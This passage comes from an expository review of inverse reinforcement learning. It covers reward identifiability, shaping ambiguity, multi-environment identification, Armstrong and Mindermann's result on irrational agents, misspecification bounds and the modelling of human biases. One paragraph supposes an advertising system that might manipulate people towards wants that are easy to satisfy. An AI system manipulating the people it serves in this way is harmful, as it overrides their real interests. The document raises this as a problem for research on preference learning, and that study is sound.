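Another ambiguity arises when rewards depend on the state an action leads to, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls S′-redistribution. If a bus is late half the time, a commuter who loses 2 points on every ride behaves exactly like one who loses 4 points when the bus is late and nothing when it is on time, since both lose 2 on average. If the service improves so that only one bus in ten is late, the first commuter still loses 2 points per ride, but the second loses only 0.4 on average. A planner who inferred the wrong reward would misjudge how many people the improvement would attract.

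Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, then for any chosen value, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem rules out a guarantee that this class of rewards will transfer. It doesn't show how often learned rewards fail in practice, because an algorithm's built-in bias may happen to select a good one.

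### How much one environment leaves open

How much behaviour reveals about the reward depends on how the person chooses. Perfect optimisers reveal only which actions are best in each state, so someone who prefers "right" by 1 point behaves the same as someone who prefers it by 1,000. People who follow the Boltzmann rule reveal more, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much worse each mistake is than the best action. Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for the demonstrator in maximum causal entropy IRL.

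Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit a causal-entropy demonstrator, when the reward depends only on the state and the action:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π is the observed policy, and v can be any list of numbers, one for each state. For each choice of v, the formula gives exactly one reward under which the person would behave as observed and each state s would have value v(s). Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust warn about. The terms in v have the form of potential shaping, with v in place of −Φ.

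With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only three independent frequencies per state, because the four must add up to 1. That makes 300, which leaves a gap of 100. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to each choice combining an immediate reward with the value of what follows. A person may take the bus because the ride is pleasant or because of where it goes, and the choice reflects only the total.

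Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action in every state, for example that doing nothing has a reward of zero. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and connects it with a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In the example above, assuming that going left and leaving both have a reward of 0 would recover the true reward. But the behaviour would be the same if leaving R really had a reward of 5, so it can't confirm the assumption.

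### Watching people in more than one environment

Changing the environment can distinguish between rewards that a longer record of behaviour in the original environment cannot. In the example, let D be how much more immediate reward "right" gives than "left", and let F be how much more it is worth to be in R than in L. At β = 1, the log odds of going right are D + F. If the person goes right 73 per cent of the time, D + F = 1. After the swap, the log odds are D − F. If the person still goes right 73 per cent of the time, D − F = 1, so D = 1 and F = 0. The shaped reward has D = −4 and F = 5, so it would have predicted that the person almost always goes left after the swap. The roadworks revealed what the driver cared about in the same way.

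Two people who share a reward but discount the future differently can also provide two different equations, because adding a discount factor γ changes the first equation to D + γF.

Cao and colleagues prove this in general. The two environments must have the same states and actions, the two people must share a reward, and the observer must know β, both discount factors and all the transition probabilities. If the environments also differ in the right way, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward values in both. There may also be no reward that fits both policies, which would mean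 that the two people have different goals or that the model of choice is wrong.

The condition is hard to check in that form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. Stack the results for all the actions. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if

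rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent columns. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, exactly what the condition requires. A grid of 100 squares also passed when one expert's moves went astray 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent. If only the discount factors differ, the actions have to lead to sufficiently different places. More exactly, the only way to number the states so that all actions have the same expected next number, whatever the current state, must be to give every state the same number.

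A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. In 2021 Kuno Kim and colleagues studied people who plan over a fixed number of steps, with a reward that stays the same throughout, in an environment without chance. On the last step, the person has only the immediate reward and any known final payoff to consider, so the choice reflects the immediate reward. Earlier choices then help to determine the rest of the reward. The deadline is enough if the person can stay put in the starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and plans over at least d + 1 steps. A person who can only alternate between home and work cannot stay put, and one could add a point to every reward at home and subtract 1/γ points from every reward at work without changing any choice. Cao and colleagues extend Kim's result to random environments. The observer also needs many recordings with the same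 deadline, because one long recording shows each stage only once.

Amin and Singh go furthest and let the observer design the environments. They assume the person is a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state. In the first experiments, the person chooses between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In later experiments, the person chooses between staying in a state for good and taking a gamble that ends in the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which shows where each state lies between the two extremes. For 1,000 states and an error of 1 per cent, this takes about 27 experiments, because the number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the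 permitted error.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left an average error of more than 5 on the square the method got most wrong. When a person walks past a square to reach a bigger prize, their path doesn't show whether they value that square. Extra mazes help because a new wall can force the person to choose between the two.

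Letting the machine interact with the person does not by itself identify a unique reward. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2016 proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lets a person act to clear up the machine's uncertainty about the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this proposal considers only one environment, so the ambiguity remains.

### What extra environments cannot settle

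Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment that contains an exogenous variable, one that develops on its own whatever people do, such as the weather. Whether the commuter gets 10 points of pleasure from every sunny day or none, she chooses the same transport, because she can't change the weather. Watching commuters in rainier towns doesn't help, because they can't change it either. This ambiguity does no harm when planning her journey to work, but it would matter if a machine were choosing a city for her to live in.

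Restricting the reward to a few known features can help identify it. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a company that decides how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the algorithm recovered the weights exactly. These features were certain to be the right ones because the simulated company's true reward was built from them.

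A pair of environments can also pass the rank test and still provide very little evidence about the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves between a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75 per cent of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25 per cent of the time, except that one action taken in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely. However slight that effect is, the pair passes the rank test. But because the agent's actions hardly matter in either environment, its behaviour is almost random, and a reward with the sign reversed fits nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions do matter,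 a machine trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted value.

From a finite record, an observer can often establish no more than "nearly as well". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much two environments differ, based on the angles between the sets of shaping changes each allows. They prove that observing two experts in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover a reward that transfers, within a stated error, to any other environment with the same states and actions. Observing one expert is enough only when the environment changes slightly.

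Rolland and colleagues suggest collecting such data by watching one person adapt as the environment changes, which they consider common in economics and finance. Roadworks, new prices and new bus timetables are examples. But the person's reward has to stay fixed while the environment changes. Someone who moves from a village to a city may acquire new tastes along with new transport options, and the calculation would treat the new tastes as evidence about the old ones. Using several people requires them to share a reward, and using differences in patience requires the observer to know each person's discount factor. The experiments that support these theorems use simulated agents designed to meet all these conditions.

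Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward that reproduces current travel does not necessarily give credible predictions about a toll or a road closure. They find only limited evidence from actual interventions and from transfer between networks, even though transport research should be a favourable case, with well-mapped road networks and millions of recorded trips.

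### When the ambiguity does no harm

If a machine will act in the same environment where it learned, any reward with the same best policies as the true reward is sufficient, and Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to identify one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider such a reward adequate for imitating a skill, but not for understanding a person's preferences.

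An ambiguous reward may still produce optimal behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. An engineer who knows the new environment's transition probabilities can check this condition before deployment. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four experts in different wind conditions was enough for a machine to act optimally under any other wind pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

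Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can remove some of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's judgements follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, enough comparisons of every possible piece would determine the reward of every step that can occur. In the example, asking whether the single step "right" is better than the single step "left" would distinguish the true reward (1 against 0) from the shaped one (−4 against 0). People would have to judge the step without thinking about where it leads, which may be hard. Comparisons of complete runs from the starting point, which are closer to how people judge a chatbot's answers, leave much of the shaping ambiguity.

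Instead of picking one reward, a learner can keep every reward that fits, called the feasible reward set. In the example's original environment, going right is best under all the feasible rewards. After the swap, the best action depends on which reward is used, so a machine that had kept the whole set would have a reason to ask before acting. If it had kept only the shaped reward, it would have gone left with no indication that another action might be better.

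*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) extended this approach to groups of imperfect demonstrators. Somebody declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their declared limit under that reward. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the set can approach the one a perfect demonstrator would give, even though none of them is close to perfect.

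They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero is ideal. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it rewarded what most demonstrators did, and most walked past any given portal. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools and five demonstrators, each competent with one tool. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for one with at most one mistake 75 per cent of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64 per cent with one.

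Both tests used the same environment as the demonstrations, so they are not evidence of transfer. The method also needs the declared limits, and if nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, which weakens the guarantee that the true reward stays in the set. Even a perfect demonstrator would leave many rewards in the set, including one that assigns the same value to everything. To train a machine, the researchers still had to pick a single reward. They used a rule of thumb, as Ng and Russell did in preferring wide margins, and chose the reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be bad.

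## What happens when people are not rational in the way the method assumes?

Most IRL algorithms assume either that people choose perfectly or that their mistakes are random, with worse mistakes being rarer. Many real mistakes fit neither assumption. The smoker in the earlier example, who has been trying to quit for years, may still light a cigarette every evening. An observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude from this regularity that the smoker prefers to smoke.

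### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who assumes nothing about how rational people are. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a planner and a reward together explain the observed policy π if

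p(R) = π

The observer's task is otherwise as easy as possible, because the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, and so can predict every action.

Even so, every reward function fits the person's policy π. For any reward R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π.

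Suppose the commuter always cycles in dry weather and always takes the bus in the rain. All of these explanations predict her behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | She dislikes delay and wet clothes | Chooses well |
| Reversed | She likes delay and wet clothes | Chooses as badly as possible |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Ignores the reward, cycles when it is dry and takes the bus when it rains |
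| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate because they restate the behaviour without explaining it. A machine that used the reversed explanation would act to make the person late and wet, which she wants to avoid.

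Observing people in a second environment can rule out some of the rewards that fit their behavior in the first if they choose rationally, but it doesn't help here. If the commuter moves to a town with more buses, the observer sees more of her choices, but each kind of explanation can still fit all of them.

A machine that can't identify the reward might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. A bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues limits how far caution can help. For any policy π,

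max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where Reg is regret. The maximum on the left is over all rewards, and the one on the right is over all rewards and all policies π′. Whatever the machine does, some reward makes its loss at least half as bad as the worst loss possible.

A machine that chooses once between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1, can lose at most 2, by taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If it always picks the same action, it risks that full loss. Tossing a fair coin cuts the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy can cut it further. This bound describes the worst case, though. A machine with some reason to think one reward more likely than another could expect to do better, but it is unclear where that reason would come from.

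### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

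If a program outputs a planner and a reward that together explain the commuter's behaviour, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward and output her policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines are also enough to turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. The greedy one needs an instruction to reward whatever the policy does and another to pick the action with the highest reward. So the degenerate explanations are all at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible explanation.

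Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity. For any planner p, −p denotes the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives the same behaviour as applying p to R and adds only two minus signs to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full explanation has to specify how strong this bias is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions that people disagree about. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational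 after hearing an argument. Answering these questions requires information beyond the behaviour itself.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward, while every degenerate explanation takes pages to write. The theorem therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages. A language is reasonable if building the degenerate and reversed explanations from any other explanation adds at most c bits to the program, where c is a number that, in the paper's words, "we feel is intuitively low enough".

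The restriction is mild, although it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Ordinary programming languages meet it easily, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. A language in which the correct explanation was the shortest would need a built-in theory of human wants and mistakes, so its designer would already have had to solve the problem that simplicity was supposed to solve.

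Another problem is that the number c lets two explanations count as similarly complex in the theorem even when their probabilities are very different. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as likely as another. The theorem therefore does not prove that the reversed explanation is as probable as the reasonable one, but it also gives no reason to expect the reasonable one to be more probable. The shortest program may well be one that records the commuter's delay and wetness as positive numbers and picks the action with the lowest total. Anybody who read those numbers as rewards would get her preferences backwards.

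Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations remain among the simplest even if the measure also counts a program's running time, provided that planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

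### The assumptions an observer has to add

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and no observation of behaviour could establish them. One candidate is the assumption that what the smoker says about cigarettes in a calm moment is better evidence of her values than whether she lights the next one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

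In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if Bob held the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

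If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might settle the question, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but we would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both games and plays competently in both.

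The same ambiguity applies when a machine changes people's behaviour. Suppose an advertising system shows people manipulative adverts and then observes that they buy the product. The purchases could mean that people like the product or that the adverts got them to act against their own interests. A system that gave the first explanation even a small probability could have a reason to manipulate people if it could steer them towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

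Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018) that nobody knows how to work out even roughly what a person wants from their behaviour. In his view, this is so even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations. More data makes predictions of behaviour more accurate, but those predictions include the person's mistakes. To make better decisions than the person, a machine also needs to know which actions are mistakes, and accurate predictions alone don't show this.

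These arguments rule out learning what people value from their behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with assumptions, which is how every IRL algorithm works. Boltzmann rationality, for example, is a strong assumption about the planner that excludes the degenerate explanations, though it is not exactly true of anyone. Its usefulness depends on how much a moderate error in the assumption distorts the inferred reward.

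### A driver who doesn't know every route

In the earlier example, a driver chose between route A, which takes 10 minutes but passes a school, and route B, which is longer but avoids it. The driver chose B on 80 per cent of days when it took 15 minutes and on 50 per cent when it took 20. These choices implied that avoiding the school was worth 10 minutes to the driver.

That calculation assumed that the driver always knew about both routes. Suppose instead that the driver knows of route A on only 60 per cent of days, perhaps because the navigation app often fails to show it, and otherwise takes B. All the trips on route A then fall within that 60 per cent. When B takes 15 minutes, the driver takes A on 20 per cent of all days, which is one third of the days on which there is a choice. The odds of choosing B on those days are 2 to 1, so

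−5w_t + w_s = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

When B takes 20 minutes, the driver takes A on 50 per cent of all days, or five sixths of the days with a choice. The odds of choosing B are 1 to 5:

−10w_t + w_s = −ln 5 ≈ −1.61

Subtracting gives w_t = 0.46 and w_s = 3.0. Avoiding the school is now worth 6.5 minutes instead of 10.

Both sets of weights fit the data perfectly and make similar predictions for similar conditions. If B takes 17 minutes, 7 more than A, the driver who always knows about both routes should take B on 70 per cent of days, and the driver who sometimes doesn't know about A should take it on 67 per cent. It would take roughly 900 days of records to detect this difference with any confidence. But the two sets of weights give opposite advice for those days. The extra 7 minutes are worth it to somebody who would accept 10 to avoid the school, but not to somebody who would accept only 6.5. A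 machine that assumed full knowledge would therefore recommend B to the less informed driver, who would be better off taking A, and the driver's habit of taking B on most such days would seem to confirm the advice.

More extreme conditions would expose the error. If B took 30 minutes, the fully informed driver would take it on about 6 per cent of days and the other driver on 40 per cent. But the other driver might know about A and take B on those days to run an errand. An errand is part of what the driver wants, whereas ignorance of A is part of the planner. Telling the driver about A every morning would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a driver who hadn't known about A would start to use it more.

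This kind of error is a mistake about the choice set, the options a person is really choosing among. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes more generally and found that some have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about people are harmless. In their framework, an observer with unlimited data finds a reward that would produce the observed policy if the assumed model of the person were true. Skalse and Abate then compare that reward with the true one by two standards. The looser standard requires both rewards to have the same best policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

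| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

The looser standard requires only that the person takes the best action more often than any other and never rules an action out completely. Mistakes don't have to become exponentially rarer as they get worse, which makes Boltzmann rationality look quite safe. But the smoker fails even this test every evening, and the uninformed driver fails it too. When B takes 17 minutes, A is better by the driver's own standards, but the driver takes B on two days out of three.

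None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the looser standard. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking, but they could not test this because their method only classified two rewards as equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used a measure of distance between rewards, which they and colleagues had introduced in 2023, to prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking.

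The distance between two rewards runs from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave an observer with a reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

The proof uses potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged only for a particular discount factor. Suppose the commuter can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and going straight is better by 5 points. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. An altered reward adds 900 points for entering the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it for work one step later. Under the observer's assumption, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer can't distinguish the altered reward from the original.

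If the commuter's true discount factor is 0.89, the changes add up to 900 − 890 = 10. The altered reward makes stopping at the café 5 points better instead of 5 points worse. A smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect if the added numbers were larger. This matters because an observer rarely knows a person's discount factor. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range.

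They also prove that very small differences in behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. For example, two people with weak but opposite preferences both choose almost at random. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large while only a small part of it affects behaviour. The theorem covers every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. It matters even when the model is correct, because an observer with a limited record of behaviour never knows the policy exactly.

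All these results concern the worst case. A reward that gives a commuter 900 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving is implausible, and an algorithm that preferred small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding implausible rewards might restore some guarantees. The true reward would have to be among those that remain, however, and nobody knows how to decide which rewards to exclude for human values. Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be "prohibitively difficult".

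### When a better model of people gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They asked whether the inferred reward is sure to improve as the model of human behaviour improves. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which shows how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

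The first result from Hong and colleagues is also negative. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an almost perfect model of their behaviour can still produce an error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible error. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to match the particular actions the observer happened to record.

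Their positive result excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

Halving the error in the model of the person then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

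For people who are too impatient, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, but the multiple can be very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.89, their formula gives a limit of about 7.3. For comparison, the divergence for the uninformed driver is about 0.29 when B takes 20 minutes, if the model has the right weights but assumes that the driver knows both routes. So the formula guarantees that the divergence shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but not that it is small.

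The log-concavity condition can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward fits the data, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate add that nobody has established how often the condition holds, and they criticise the measure of error because two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders.

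In the experiments, each learner had to infer a single number. On small grids, the number was the value of a goal that the demonstrator could reach only by passing squares of lava, while a safer square was worth 1. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping in a wrong direction, and others were too impatient. In the video game Lunar Lander, the number was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward.

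Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to copy these games, treated this policy as the true human behaviour, and gave the learner a model that mixed it with near-optimal play. As the policy's share of the mix rose, the inferred landing position became more accurate. This shows that a good model of people's errors is valuable, but it doesn't show how to get one, because the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

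The two groups' results are compatible. If the reward has only one unknown parameter, the large cancelling bonuses in the café example cannot arise, and moderate errors in the model may do little harm. An engineer who needs to know where a pilot is trying to land is in roughly this position. Someone trying to learn everything a person values is much closer to the situation that Skalse and Abate describe.

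### Modelling known biases

The most direct fix is to include a known bias in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value people place on a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

In a standard form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is D days away is worth r / (1 + D) today. Suppose the smoker gets 3 points from a cigarette at once and would get 8 points from better health four days later if she didn't smoke it. In the evening, the cigarette is worth 3 and the health benefit 8/5 = 1.6, so she smokes. A week in advance, the cigarette is worth 3/8, or about 0.38, and the health benefit 8/12, or about 0.67, so she plans not to smoke. An observer who sees only that she smokes, and assumes ordinary discounting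 by a factor of 0.9 a day, concludes that the health benefit is worth less than 4.6 points to her. An observer who knows how she discounts can explain both her plan and her smoking with a value of 8.

Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences and biases together, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance whether a person has a given bias. They also asked human participants to infer preferences from the same choices. Like the algorithm, the participants attributed some choices to false beliefs or temptation. This is evidence that some of the algorithm's normative assumptions match people's own, but it doesn't establish that those assumptions are right. The method also covers only the biases built into it.

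Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested a wider range of biases in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). They simulated irrational people by changing the equation that defines the value of an action. Treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational could lead to worse results than ignoring the behaviour and relying on the prior. But when the learner knew the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one.

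Suppose somebody can stop for cake now, worth 1 point, or continue to a dinner three steps away. If a perfectly patient person walks past the cake, an observer learns only that the dinner is worth more than 1. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 values the dinner at an eighth of its worth, so if they walk past the cake, the dinner must be worth more than 8. The observer can draw this stronger conclusion only if they know the discount factor. If the dinner is worth 5, the impatient person stops for cake, and an observer who assumes patience will conclude that the dinner is worth less than 1.

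### Learning biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn how demonstrators plan (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated demonstrators with various biases planned across many similar tasks, then used the network to infer the demonstrators' rewards.

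Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the demonstrator's planning from the reward, so two extra assumptions were tried. In one version, the learner received the true rewards for some tasks, from which it could learn how the demonstrator planned. In the other, the network started close to Boltzmann rationality and moved away from it only as far as the behaviour required. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The first requires somebody to know what the demonstrator wants in at least some situations, and the second presumes that people are nearly rational.

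Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and the accuracy lost by using it instead of an exact planner outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know.

### Limited foresight in two road tasks

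*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from psychological findings that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number varies with the situation, then uses an algorithm to learn the details from recordings of real people.

They started from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward against each other, but trained four policies for each participant instead of one. All four share one reward, but each adds it up explicitly over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in a pedestrian task and from 12 to 24 in a driving task, and makes its own estimate of the value of everything after that. A router network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

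In the pedestrian task, 52 people guided a figure across roads in a simulator within 30 seconds. In the driving task, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training and used them to test how often participants took the action that each method predicted as most likely. They also tested a version that used only one of the four policies.

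| Method | Pedestrian task | Driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The new method clearly predicted people better than standard adversarial IRL. It also came closer to people's behaviour when it acted on its own. In the pedestrian task, the share of time it stood still differed from the participants' by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 15.5 for the standard method. But behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, predicted individual actions better than either method. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as cloning.

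The improvement in prediction came with little change in the reward. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the standard method and the new one learned for each participant, and found an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the driving task. Running the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, respectively. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better model of how people plan. In the pedestrian task, both rewards favoured moving forward over standing still in all 10 types of situation compared, although participants stood still more often in 6 of them. The rewards could be right, with the caution coming from planning ahead, or they could leave out part of what the participants cared about.

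The researchers also added their own terms to the learned reward when they trained the policies. At the end of each practice run in the pedestrian task, they gave a bonus for crossing successfully and penalties for colliding or running out of time. In the driving task, they added a penalty for a collision. Some of the resemblance to human behaviour may therefore come from these additions.

The inferred planning depth is also hard to interpret. If each policy's estimate of later value were perfect, all the depths would give the same training signal on average, so the differences between them depend partly on errors in those estimates. Kim and colleagues checked the inferred depths against questionnaires. Participants whose depth varied less tended to be more anxious (correlation −0.295), but controlling for task score weakened the correlation to −0.225, which was not statistically significant.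 More impulsive participants changed their depth more when a vehicle was near, but towards shorter planning in the pedestrian task and longer planning in the driving task. Only the driving result was statistically significant, and the measure behind it was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

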